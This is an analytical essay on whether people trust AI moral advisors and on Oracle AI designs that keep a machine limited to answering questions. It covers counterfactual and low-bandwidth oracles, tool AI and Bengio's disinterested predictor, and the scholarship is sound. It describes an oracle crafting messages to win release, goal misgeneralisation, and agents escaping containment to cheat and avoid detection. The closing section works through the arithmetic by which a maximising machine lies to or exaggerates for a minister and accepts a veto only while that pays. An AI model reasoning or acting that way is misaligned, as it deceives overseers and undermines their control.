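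Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, found no sign that people care whether a human can overrule a machine. They ran three surveys of about a hundred people each, covering 18 kinds of decision, from criminal sentences to which advertisements consumers see. Some participants read that humans could override the computer, and others read that humans could not. In all three surveys, this made no significant difference to whether people preferred computers or humans to decide, even after the researchers added reminders before each question.

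The surveys were small enough to miss a modest effect, so they do not prove that people are indifferent to a human veto. They could also be consistent with the surgery study, because people may care more about who normally decides than about a veto that someone might seldom use. A machine that a human can override still decides by default, whereas an advised doctor makes every decision. If that difference matters to people, a calculator that ordered bed nets unless the minister objected within a day would reassure them less than one that waited for the minister's order.

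People's preferences in these surveys correlated with how good they thought computers were at complicated tasks and how familiar they were with computers making the decision in question, but not consistently with personality or political outlook. Kramer and colleagues then tried to change people's minds about kidney exchanges, in which patients with incompatible donors swap donors. After reading a short article about the exchanges, participants moved about half a point towards computers on a five-point scale. Some versions of the article mentioned that computers already did this work or had higher success rates, but even a version that only raised the possibility of computers doing it had an effect.

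A follow-up with 154 people suggests that participants took the computers' existing use as a sign that they worked well. Those who imagined hearing only that computers already coordinated exchanges moved 0.78 points towards computers. Those who also imagined hearing that nobody yet had enough data to compare success rates moved 0.29 points towards humans.

Bigman and Gray tested whether a better record would make people more willing to choose the machine in the surgery case. They asked 201 people to choose between HealthComp and Dr Jones, this time without the option of advice. In the group told that both made successful decisions 75% of the time, 7% chose the machine. In the group told that the machine's success rate was 95% and the doctor's 75%, 72% chose the machine.

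In another version, each participant judged only one decision-maker. Everyone read that doctors' decisions succeed 75% of the time on average. They then read about either HealthComp or Dr Jones, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%, and rated how permissible it was for that decision-maker to decide. The success rate made no significant difference to the ratings. HealthComp with a 95% success rate scored 2.63 and Dr Jones with 75% scored 2.94, a difference just short of statistical significance.

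Patients and voters seldom see a machine's record next to a human's. If a hospital announces that a program will make certain decisions, people judge the announcement by itself, and these results suggest that even an excellent record might do little to win them over. An official who compares two proposals' success rates side by side is more like the participants who mostly chose the machine. Officials and the public could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same figures.

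The two versions also asked different questions. Someone may think it improper for a machine to decide whether a child has an operation and still choose the machine over a doctor who fails five times as often. Many of the 72% might have preferred Dr Jones with HealthComp's recommendation, but that was not an option, so the result does not show that people would rather have the machine act than advise.

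A utilitarian calculator's record would be less likely to impress people than HealthComp's. Everyone agrees that the operation has succeeded if Jason can walk, but the calculator's standard for success is finding the option with the largest total wellbeing. People who reject that standard would have no reason to be impressed by a 95% success rate, and some might find it alarming.

### Trust in utilitarian advisors

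Participants in the surgery study weren't told what moral view their machine advisor held. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) measured how much people trust advisors that reason like utilitarians. They ran four preregistered studies with a total of 2,604 British participants. The machines in these studies only gave advice, so the results don't show how people feel about machines that act.

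This work draws on research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm performs as well or better. Myers and Everett cite experiments in which people lost confidence in a statistical model faster than in a human after both made the same mistake. In others, people gave identical advice more weight when they thought it came from a human expert. Moral advisors are also harder to judge, because there is often no agreed answer to check their advice against.

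The first study, with 1,008 people, used two kinds of dilemma. In one, someone must harm a person as a means of saving others, for example by smothering a crying baby so that soldiers do not find the people hiding in a cellar. In the other, the harm is a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a hospital room with several patients to a room with one. Each participant saw two advisors, either both human or both AI. One recommended the sacrifice for the greater good, and the other rejected it because killing is wrong.

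Participants trusted the AI advisors less than the human ones, although both gave the same advice for the same reasons. Myers and Everett report a standardised coefficient (β) of 0.12 for this difference, and they treated 0.3 as a small to medium effect when they planned the study. Participants were also less willing to rely on the AI again (β = 0.25) and would blame someone more for following its advice (β = 0.22). A minister would therefore have a political reason to ignore a calculator's good recommendation, since the public might be harsher on the minister if following it went badly.

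Myers and Everett found that people trusted a utilitarian advisor less than one who rejected the sacrifice when the harm was a means, and more when it was a side effect. This difference largely followed people's own opinions. About 70% favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect dilemmas, compared with 42% when the harm was a means. Once the researchers accounted for agreement with the advice, people trusted utilitarian advisors slightly less in both kinds of dilemma. The coefficient for the type of advice was 0.09 in each, compared with 0.48 and 0.58 for agreement.

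The second study, with 1,030 people, kept the dilemmas about harm as a means and added some about helping strangers impartially. In one, a man can give his savings to a malaria charity that would save many children, or help pay for a guide dog for his son's classmate. Utilitarian advisors recommended the malaria charity, and non-utilitarian ones said that people have special duties to those close to them. Participants again trusted AI advisors less than human ones (β = 0.29), and overall they trusted utilitarian advisors less than non-utilitarian ones (β = 0.42).

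Only 22% of participants favoured the utilitarian option in the dilemmas about helping strangers, compared with 45% in the dilemmas about killing. Once Myers and Everett accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice, advisors who favoured strangers lost no significant trust. Advisors who recommended killing still lost some (β = 0.11), and humans lost more than AIs. People may therefore accept a utilitarian recommendation from a machine that they would hold against a person. Myers and Everett suggest that this could make an artificial advisor useful, because it could raise options that a human would be reluctant to mention.

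Participants also expected AI to be utilitarian. In the second study, non-utilitarian advice surprised them more when it came from an AI than from a human, and the reverse was true of utilitarian advice. In a later study, 377 people saw four advisors, without being told what they were, and chose the one most likely to be an AI. Almost half (48.5%) picked the one that always recommended sacrificing one person to save more, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

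This may help explain why people are wary of moral machines in general. A participant who reads that a computer will decide about parole may already imagine a machine that adds up benefits and ignores everything else. Myers and Everett offer this as a possible explanation but did not test it, for example by telling some participants that the machine was not utilitarian.

Participants who agreed with a human advisor tended to expect to agree again in future, while those who agreed with an AI were more inclined to think that its next recommendation would differ from their own view. The difference was small in both studies that measured it (β = 0.10 and 0.19), but it gives people a reason to let an AI advise but not act. A minister who likes the plan to send bed nets north but doubts that the next recommendation will be as sensible would want to see each one before anyone carries it out.

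### Why utilitarians lose trust

People judge human utilitarians similarly. Myers and Everett describe work by Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) that used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing one man off a bridge would save five people on the tracks below. Participants rated someone who refused to push the man as more trustworthy than someone who would. They also showed more trust in the person who refused when playing a trust game, in which one player hands over money and depends on the other to return a share.

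One explanation is that people look for safe partners, and a friend or colleague who would never sacrifice you is safer than one who would do so to save more people. Someone who refuses to push the man shows a commitment to individuals that others may later depend on. In line with this, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett found that people distrusted a utilitarian less if he or she had found the decision very difficult. A calculator would have trouble reducing distrust this way, since few people would believe that a machine agonised over its answer.

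Another possible explanation for the trust gap is that utilitarians are harder to predict. If you follow a rule such as "do not kill", others know what to expect, but if you do whatever produces the most good, your behaviour depends on facts they may not know. Myers and Everett cite research by Turpin and colleagues (2021) in which the trust gap disappeared when the utilitarian seemed more predictable. However, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett found evidence against this explanation. Their participants preferred someone who respected other people's wishes, even if that meant breaking a rule, to someone who followed rules whatever the consequences.

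The study with four unnamed advisors helps us compare these explanations. In its scenario, a gunman will blow up a building unless one employee kills a colleague. The scenario is then changed so that either the employee is a woman instead of a man, which should make no moral difference, or about a thousand lives are at stake instead of five. One advisor always recommended the killing and another always opposed it. A third changed its answer only when about a thousand lives were at stake, and the fourth changed it only when the employee was a woman.

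Participants most trusted the advisor that always opposed killing and least trusted the one swayed by the employee's sex. They agreed about equally with the advisor that always opposed killing and the one that changed its answer when a thousand lives were at stake, but they trusted the first more, which supports the predictability account. Predictability doesn't fully explain their trust, however, because they trusted the advisor that always recommended killing much less than the one that always opposed it, though both were equally consistent. This difference remained after Myers and Everett accounted for how much participants agreed with each advisor.

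Everyone would know the rule a utilitarian calculator follows, but few could predict what the rule would require, especially if the machine's forecasts were much better than theirs. A more skilled machine's recommendations could be even harder to predict, because it would find more options that nobody else had considered.

The reaction to utilitarians also depends on their role. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Everett and colleagues had about 23,000 people in 22 countries judge political leaders. Leaders lost trust if they endorsed harming some people for the greater good, for instance by making people carry tracing devices. They gained trust if they wanted to send medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good instead of reserving it for their own citizens. An earlier study found that people who favour the greater good over their own circle seem worse friends but better leaders.

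Myers and Everett's dilemmas about impartial help were all private, so they do not show how people would react to an AI that advised a government. Participants disliked hearing that a man should pass over his son's classmate, but the public might still like a health ministry's calculator that treated every district alike, because its role is closer to a leader's than to a friend's.

Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, reports an experiment in China in which Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao had 447 people talk to a chatbot before it gave a scripted answer to a dilemma. Participants credited the chatbot with slightly more moral emotion when it accepted harm to one person to save several than when it refused. Zhang suggests that they saw this answer as concern for saving lives rather than cold calculation. The participants were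 mostly young, urban and well educated. The finding concerns how caring the chatbot seemed and does not show that they would have let it decide.

### What happens when people read the advice

Most of the evidence so far comes from people who read a sentence or two about a computer or an advisor. Language models can give long, reasoned answers to moral questions, and people often like those answers. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from the model GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column *The Ethicist*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's,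 and about equally nuanced.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had found much the same in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*. They asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who had written them, and GPT-4's were rated higher than those by university students. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the advantage to the way the model writes. If that is right, the ratings reflect writing style more than moral insight. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that tests of AI's ethical ability based on *The Ethicist* call for some scepticism because the column's questions are so difficult.

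Participants in these studies did not know that they were reading a machine's advice when they rated it. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested how much that matters. They compared Appiah's advice on 20 dilemmas from *The Ethicist* with advice from GPT-4, which they had given one of his replies as a model so that the styles would be similar. They divided 642 people into three groups. In the group that saw only the dilemmas, 72.6% wanted advice from a human expert rather than an AI such as ChatGPT. In the group that read both pieces of advice with their sources, 53.2% preferred the human's. In the group that read both with the sources hidden, 46.3% did.

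The difference between the last two figures is the better measure of algorithm aversion, since both groups compared the same kinds of text and answered the same question. Knowing the source raised the human's share by about seven points. The larger fall, from 72.6% to 53.2%, is harder to interpret because the first group said whom they would rather ask, while the second said which advice was more useful. A person can find the machine's answer more useful and still prefer to ask a human about a moral problem.

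These results suggest that people who say they want human advice may accept a machine's once they have read it, and perhaps even come to prefer it. But the ratings do not show that anyone wanted GPT-4 to act on its answers, and GPT-4 is not a utilitarian calculator. Advice on *The Ethicist*'s everyday problems can please readers by balancing several considerations. A calculator that reduced the same problem to one total might please them less, especially if it recommended something they thought wrong.

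### Greater intelligence and real stakes

None of the machines in these experiments was far more capable than any human in every field. People might be more cautious about such a machine, or might think its judgement deserved more respect. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine studies with nearly 4,000 people on how people connect intelligence with morality. In several studies, participants read about an AI whose intelligence suddenly increased.

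In some of the studies, Myers and Everett defined intelligence as the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, so a very intelligent machine could have terrible goals. Participants still expected the more intelligent AI to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. In one study of 362 people, trust in the AI rose by about one standard deviation after it became more intelligent, while trust in a human who had become more intelligent did not rise significantly.

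Many AI safety researchers would call this a mistake. They think a machine can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal, a claim they call the orthogonality thesis. Some philosophers disagree because they think a sufficiently rational being would discover moral truths and act on them. Myers and Everett do not try to settle the dispute, but they point out that today's more capable models may behave better partly because companies train them to, so intelligence alone would be a poor reason to trust one.

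In the final study, 365 people said how they expected a leap to superintelligence to change an AI or a human. They expected the AI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Someone with both beliefs could want a superhuman calculator's advice but be afraid to let it act. However, Myers and Everett did not ask participants who should make the decisions.

None of these researchers asked about a machine that was both superhuman and openly utilitarian. They presented participants with utilitarian advisors of no particular ability, a medical computer with a better record than a doctor, and a superintelligent AI with no stated moral theory. Using these answers to predict how people would view a machine with both features would be guesswork, because the features may interact. People might find a high success rate reassuring in a machine that shares their aims but frightening in one that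 aims to maximise total wellbeing.

Most participants also had nothing at stake, since they would not undergo the operation, lose their own bed nets or live with the guilt of a bad decision. Bigman and Gray do cite experiments by Gogoll and Uhl (2018) in which people playing economic games preferred to delegate decisions to a human rather than a machine. Choices in a game are closer to real behaviour than ratings of an imaginary parole board, but they are still far from life-and-death decisions.

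In a small but more direct experiment, researchers could give participants real money to divide between a malaria charity and a local cause. Participants would choose among three arrangements: a program divides the money to produce the most wellbeing, the program recommends a division and the participant decides, or the participant decides alone. Researchers could vary the program's stated accuracy and how openly they described its utilitarian rule. They could then see whether people who want only advice from an average program would still insist on the final say over an excellent one.

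## How could an AI be limited to answering questions?

Engineers could limit a moral machine to giving advice by restricting what it is able to do or by shaping what it is trying to do. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined both approaches in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), the starting point for much of the later work on Oracle AI.

### Restricting a machine and shaping its aims

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed a machine that runs on one physically secure computer with no outside connection. It can read a large store of human knowledge but can't change it. A small number of people type questions and get text back. Because the whole system is in one place, its operators can save a copy and restore it at any time.

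Engineers could lock an AI in a room with no network connection. This would restrict the machine whatever its aims are, so they could rely on it without understanding how the machine thinks. But an oracle is useless unless people read its answers, and physical confinement can't stop those answers from influencing them. A machine that aimed only to answer correctly would have no reason to influence its readers. To build one, engineers would have to define a correct answer precisely and find a way to distinguish a machine with the right aim from one that behaves well only while people are watching.

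In the 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that every design should include the physical restrictions, but that these are not enough. They found problems with all the other methods they considered, but still thought that an oracle might be safer than an AI that was free to act.

One simple precaution is to reset the machine after every answer, so that it remembers nothing of the exchange. This guards against plans that unfold over many conversations and stops the machine from getting to know its questioners. Staff can also ask the same question twice in different words and compare the replies. However, a minister who asks on Monday where to send bed nets must explain the whole plan again on Tuesday to ask what to do about a flooded road, and the machine can't learn from how the first delivery went.

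Staff can also require short answers. A one-word answer gives the AI little opportunity to persuade, but it also omits the reasons. A minister who reads only "north" has no reasoning to check and can do little except follow the advice or ignore it.

A list of approved questions protects against users who are careless or malicious, or who ask something so open-ended that the answer amounts to a plan for governing. But somebody has to think of every question in advance, and a very capable advisor might be most valuable when it points out that its users have been asking the wrong question.

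Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advised people to favour narrow questions, with answers they can check and consequences they can reverse. One example is "Which of these two districts will have more malaria in March?" Anyone can count the cases in April, and if the answer was wrong, the ministry can send the next shipment of nets elsewhere. "How should humanity use its resources over the next thousand years?" is a broad question, and people could not check the answer or reverse the consequences of following it. Under total utilitarianism, however, questions like the second are the most important, because most of the wellbeing at stake may lie in the distant future. A cautious ministry would therefore use its calculator mainly on the problems that matter least by utilitarian standards.

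### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two ways to make an oracle safe even if it is arbitrarily intelligent. They assumed that the oracle's containment works and that the machine tries to get as much reward as it can. They also assumed that it could write at least one message that would lead people to release it, and that release would bring the highest possible reward, so an ordinary oracle would write that message.

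Suppose the operators always switch the machine off before anyone reads its answer. The machine then gains nothing from what readers do, but it gains nothing from a good answer either. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle solves this with a random draw:

1. Someone asks about a quantity that can be measured later, such as the number of malaria cases in the north next year.
2. The oracle writes its answer before it can know the result of the draw.
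3. Usually the draw lets people see the answer. The operators first switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then read what it wrote.
4. Occasionally the draw hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system stores it, waits for the real figure and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is therefore:

Reward = 1(hidden) × score(answer, outcome)

The term 1(hidden) equals 1 if the draw hides the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The score has to be a "proper scoring rule", under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting the value it expects. One such rule subtracts the square of the error from a fixed number.

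Suppose the oracle calculates that, if nobody reads its forecast, there is a 70% chance of 20,000 cases and a 30% chance of 40,000. The expected number is 26,000. Suppose also that its score is 1,000 minus the square of its error in thousands of cases, and that the draw hides one answer in a hundred.

| Forecast (thousands) | Score if 20 | Score if 40 | Average score | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
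| 10 | 900 | 100 | 660 | 6.60 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 600 | 880 | 8.80 |
| 26 | 964 | 804 | 916 | 9.16 |
| 40 | 600 | 1,000 | 720 | 7.20 |

The honest forecast of 26 earns the highest reward, 9.16. Suppose a forecast of 10 would please the ministry so much that it gave the oracle a bigger computer. The ministry can do this only if it reads the forecast, and in that case the oracle's reward is already zero. If the draw hides the forecast, the ministry can't react to it, and a forecast of 10 earns only 6.60. The oracle therefore has nothing to gain by influencing its readers.

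The forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it, so it may be wrong once the minister reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the draw hid a prediction, the company earned a fixed profit, which ranged from 25 down to 0 across the companies. When people saw the prediction, the company earned 70% of its fixed profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company with a fixed profit of 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6.

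The network's error fell to zero on the hidden predictions but not on the public ones. By the same formula, 10.5 is the only public prediction for this company that would have come true. An oracle rewarded for public accuracy would have learned to say 10.5 and pushed the profit up, whereas the counterfactual oracle said 6 and was wrong. This kind of error can be welcome to the ministry, for example if it reads a forecast of 26,000 cases, sends nets and ends up with 15,000.

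The design also has practical drawbacks. If a ministry asks how many cases there would be if it sent all its nets north, it has to send them north whenever the draw hides the answer, because otherwise there is no outcome to score. It also can't ask a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first might then forecast a world in which people read the second one's reply. So the ministry must decide without advice one time in a hundred. Learning is also slow, because the oracle learns only from hidden answers. At that rate, it would take about 50,000 questions to produce 500 scored answers. Hiding answers more often would speed up learning but leave the ministry without advice more often.

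A deeper problem is that the safety argument assumes the machine pursues the reward its designers chose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure called goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that produces the right behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Setting the official reward to zero would not make an oracle safe if it had learned to value readers' approval for its own sake. Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula specifies what to reward, but designers would still have to find out what goal the machine had learned.

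### Choosing from a fixed list

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, the machine picks an answer from a list that people have drawn up instead of writing free text. If the list has n entries, each reply carries at most log2(n) bits of information, which is 1 bit for yes or no, 5 bits for a choice among 32 districts and 10 bits for a choice among 1,024 plans. People can inspect every entry beforehand and remove any that looks dangerous.

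People read all of this oracle's answers, and it receives its reward afterwards. Suppose it has to name which of five districts will get the most rain next month. A suitable reward is (5 − rank) / 4, where rank is the chosen district's actual place from wettest to driest. The oracle gets 1 for naming the wettest district, 0.5 for the third wettest and 0 for the driest.

Rain is a good subject because the forecast doesn't affect it. If the ministry asked which district would have the most malaria and sent nets to the one the oracle named, cases there would drop, and the oracle would lose marks for an answer that would have been right without the nets. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend this design for questions where hearing the answer does not change which answer is best. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely answer true by giving it.

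The limit applies to each reply, so an oracle could still spread a longer message over several replies. Twenty yes-or-no answers can encode any of about a million messages. The oracle's objective must therefore be only the reward for its next answer. Dividing a question between two oracles carries a similar risk. If one supplies the first 5 bits of a 10-bit answer and the other supplies the rest, the whole answer may be harmful even if each half is harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if people can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

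A health ministry could have the machine choose from a list of plans that its staff have drafted. This is about as safe as an answer can be, since the machine can't propose anything the staff haven't already thought of, but it also can't suggest a better plan that they missed. A utilitarian calculator could still choose badly, for example by picking a plan to give all resources to super-beneficiaries if someone included one.

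### Scoring a moral answer

Both designs need something to compare an answer with, and this often exists for the factual part of a moral question. An oracle can forecast hospital admissions, deaths or people's answers to a life-satisfaction survey, and a year later an automatic system can look up the results.

The evaluative question of which outcome is better, by contrast, has no observed answer to score. Suppose that sending nets north would prevent 900 severe cases of malaria and sending them south would prevent 2,000 mild ones. If a severe case is three times as bad as a mild one, sending the nets north is better (the equivalent of 2,700 mild cases prevented, against 2,000). If it is only twice as bad, sending them south is better (2,000 against 1,800). The ministry cannot learn by counting cases whether the right number is two or three.

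The designers could choose a weight themselves and write it into the scoring rule. With a weight of three, the oracle would earn full marks for recommending the north, and with a weight of two, for recommending the south. A perfect record in either case would show that the oracle forecast the weighted total well, but the weight would still be the designers' opinion. The two designs can therefore test the facts in a moral answer but not its values.

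Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest an apparent way around this. In their example, an oracle must say which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. People could fund its choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. They allow this comparison to be entirely subjective. A ministry could copy the method by trying the oracle's plan in one district and a random plan in another, then asking a panel of citizens which result was better.

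The panel's verdict is an observable fact, so the oracle can learn to predict it. But this changes the question from what is better to what these citizens will call better. If they ignore animals or people not yet born, an oracle that takes their interests into account will score lower. The recommendation itself might also sway the panel. A counterfactual oracle would avoid that, because its reward would depend only on panels that had never seen its answer. It would tell the ministry what an uninfluenced panel would decide, which is useful, but would disappoint anyone who wanted a utilitarian calculator because ordinary moral judgement seemed biased.

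Even for the factual part of a utilitarian calculation, designers could reward only some of an oracle's forecasts for accuracy. They couldn't check a forecast of wellbeing a hundred years from now until then, and they couldn't check a forecast of an insect's wellbeing at all, because nobody can measure it. So they would have to train the oracle on outcomes that are quick and easy to measure and hope that it was just as accurate about the others. The oracle would therefore be untested on the parts of a utilitarian total that depend most on guesswork.

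### Does a good answer need a goal?

Armstrong and O'Rourke start with a machine that pursues rewards and arrange the rewards so that the pursuit does no harm. Karnofsky had argued in 2012 that this starting point was unnecessary. In a review of the Singularity Institute, a charity where Yudkowsky and others worked on giving AI safe goals, he complained that the institute and the Oracle AI paper of the same year both assumed an oracle would be an agent trapped in a box. He thought a tool, which calculates and then displays the result, would have no motive to escape.

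Karnofsky favored tools partly because he expected the alternative to go badly. He imagined a team with a formal argument that its AI's goals were safe, checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the team then switched on a vastly superhuman AI, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. A tool lets people test as they go, and they could even use one to examine a goal before giving it to any machine that acts.

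Karnofsky also answered two objections to such a tool. The first was that a tool needs data, and collecting data is a way of acting. He replied that the tool could treat its existing data as fixed and display a suggestion about what else to collect. The second was that an AI powerful enough to matter would have to improve its own code and would become an agent in the process. He thought people could run the improvement for a set number of rounds and end up with a better tool.

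Yudkowsky had argued four years earlier, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, that answering questions takes goals. Someone who is asked the time and says "7:30" wanted to reply, looked at a watch, and had at some point earned the money to buy it, even though they don't feel that any goal was involved. Yudkowsky thought that people overlook this effort when they imagine a machine that "just answers questions".

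Yudkowsky also doubted that engineers could easily define the restriction. Suppose they forbid the machine to affect the world except through its answers. Every calculation moves electrons, and a spinning hard drive pulls very slightly on everything around it, so the machine would break the rule just by running. The engineers would have to specify which effects count and which kinds of answers they meant. Yudkowsky argued that this specification is a large part of the problem of giving an AI good values, which the oracle was supposed to avoid, though he did not say that building an oracle was impossible.

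Yudkowsky is persuasive about the effort, but it doesn't follow that a machine's search for an answer must aim at anything beyond the answer. Chess programs, one of Karnofsky's examples, search enormous numbers of positions for the best move. When used as tools, they display that move and stop, whether or not anyone plays it.

Karnofsky's last step, in which the tool summarises its calculation for the user, is harder to keep free of goals than it sounds. A ranking of health plans might depend on millions of intermediate results, and the software has to select a few to show the minister. If its designers have it pick the summary that leaves the minister best informed, it is choosing words for their effect on a person. If they train it on users' ratings, it will learn to choose words that users like. Every sentence explaining a moral recommendation raises this problem, which hardly arises when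 a tool prints a route on a map.

### A predictor without a stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has led an attempt to build the separation into the training. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" with two components. The first, a model of the world, would generate theories to explain the available data, and the second would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They wanted it to help human scientists, check the actions of AI agents, and assist research on building more capable AI safely.

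They argue that today's language models pick up goals nobody intended. The models learn from human writing and may absorb human drives such as self-preservation. Companies then reward them for answers that people rate highly, which rewards them for having a certain effect on people. In a September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio pointed to agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection.

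Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the design in mathematical detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. "Disinterested" means that the predictor has no stake in the effects of its predictions. To achieve this, they change both the data and the training.

Before training, software would label almost everything people have written as a record of somebody saying something. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company claiming that its product is safe. The predictor would learn that the company made this claim on a certain date, and would have to work out from all the evidence whether it is true. When a user asks whether the product is safe, the predictor should give its own probability instead of imitating what a company or anyone else would say.

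Training scores the predictor only against a fixed set of data, never on what happens after people read its answers. If an answer has some effect, the developers may add that fact to the data for a later version as another observation to explain, but they must not choose between versions based on the effects of their answers. This rule is demanding for a business, since even withdrawing a version because customers disliked its forecasts would mean selecting predictors for their influence on people.

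A separate program decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate how likely some specified harm would be if people saw the answer and if they did not. It then compares the log-odds, which are the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds would rise by about 0.7, so a program that allows a rise of at most 0.5 would withhold the answer. The program takes consequences into account, but its rule is written out where people can inspect it.

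Bengio and colleagues also proved a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would still raise the risk of harm above an accepted level with these checks in place:

Chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by similar training error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

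The proof's conclusion depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. They imagine a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To harm 100 users over 100 critical replies each, it would have to misjudge 10,000 replies in the same direction. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000.

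They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. The figure depends heavily on independence, though. If a single flaw caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1%. They accept that nobody can calculate R or C directly. Researchers could train many predictors and look for dangerous ones among those with similar error. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

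Bengio and colleagues argue that even a very capable predictor would gain nothing by making the world easier to predict, because the effects of its answers never return to it as a reward. A harder problem is that a predictor might contain knowledge that its answers don't reveal. To reduce this risk, the system can list in plain language the claims an answer depends on. The predictor then gives each claim a probability, which is used to calculate the final figure. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a partial solution, because a network could hold information it can't put into words.

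Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that philanthropic backers gave LawZero $40 million. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to $300 million more, according to the PR Newswire press release *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*.

The 2026 paper is still a theoretical argument. It lists what the labelling software must achieve but provides no finished method, and it leaves experimental tests for later. The design also departs from how companies train their leading models, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) finds the same of most attempts to make AI safe by design. Bengio and colleagues intend their predictor to learn from labelled data from the start, so developers could not simply convert an existing language model.

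Much of the interest in the predictor is in using it to supervise other AI systems. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes a machine that would watch, judge and block models already in use. The predictor would then mostly answer questions from software, without a person reading each reply. It would still be an oracle in the sense that it only gives probabilities, but the program around it would act on them.

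A disinterested predictor could supply the forecasts for a utilitarian calculator that only reports a ranking of options. A few lines of ordinary code could multiply the forecasts by the chosen weights and display the ranking. A minister could read and change the weights.

The predictor would not output which weights the minister should choose. It would treat "pleasure is the only good" as a claim that Bentham and others have made. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether such claims can be true or false, and say that even if they can, the predictor is not guaranteed to discover the moral truth.

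They also leave people to define the harm that would make the system withhold an answer, which they call a very difficult normative question. If the ministry counted only human extinction as harm, the system would release a recommendation to spend the whole health budget on insects. If the ministry counted any loss to any person as harm, the system might refuse to recommend nets for the north, because the south would have to go without.

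## Would a utilitarian calculator answer truthfully and accept a human veto?

A maximising machine, whose own goal is to increase total wellbeing, would have a stake in what a ministry did with its answers, unlike the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose. It would give a false answer whenever it expected that to do more good than a true one, unless its design prevented this. It would accept a human veto only while it expected people's refusals to improve the outcome.

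### When a false answer does more good

Suppose a health minister asks a maximising machine which of three policies is best. Policy A would produce 100 units of wellbeing, policy B would produce 60, and policy C, which continues what the ministry already does, would produce 20. The machine predicts that the minister would follow advice to adopt A with a probability of only 0.1, because A means closing popular hospitals, and advice to adopt B with a probability of 0.9. If the minister rejects the advice, the ministry continues with C.

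| Answer | If the minister follows it | If the minister rejects it | Expected wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A is best" | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 28 |
| "B is best" | 0.9 × 60 = 54 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 | 56 |

The machine answers that B is best, although it calculated that A is. It has made no arithmetic mistake and is pursuing exactly the goal its makers gave it. According to *Publicity in morality*, the standard form of act-consequentialism judges all acts by their consequences, including blaming, punishing and recommending.

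A machine rewarded only for accuracy would name A. The minister's reaction would not affect its score, at least if designers rewarded it like a counterfactual oracle, only for answers that nobody reads.

The maximising machine would tell the truth if the chance of the minister following its advice to adopt A were above 0.45, so it is most honest with people who already agree with it or trust it completely. The same reasoning can lead it to exaggerate, so that the minister adopts the best policy for a false reason. For example, if claiming that A would produce 300 units raised the chance of the minister adopting A from 0.1 to 0.8, that answer would have an expected value of 84 units.

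The risk of discovery gives the machine some reason to be honest. The lie about B gains 28 units. If the machine's future advice is worth 1,000 units, and a minister who discovered the lie would never consult it again, lying is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 2.8%. That risk might keep a machine honest about next year's malaria cases, but it is a much weaker deterrent for forecasts that nobody can check for a century.

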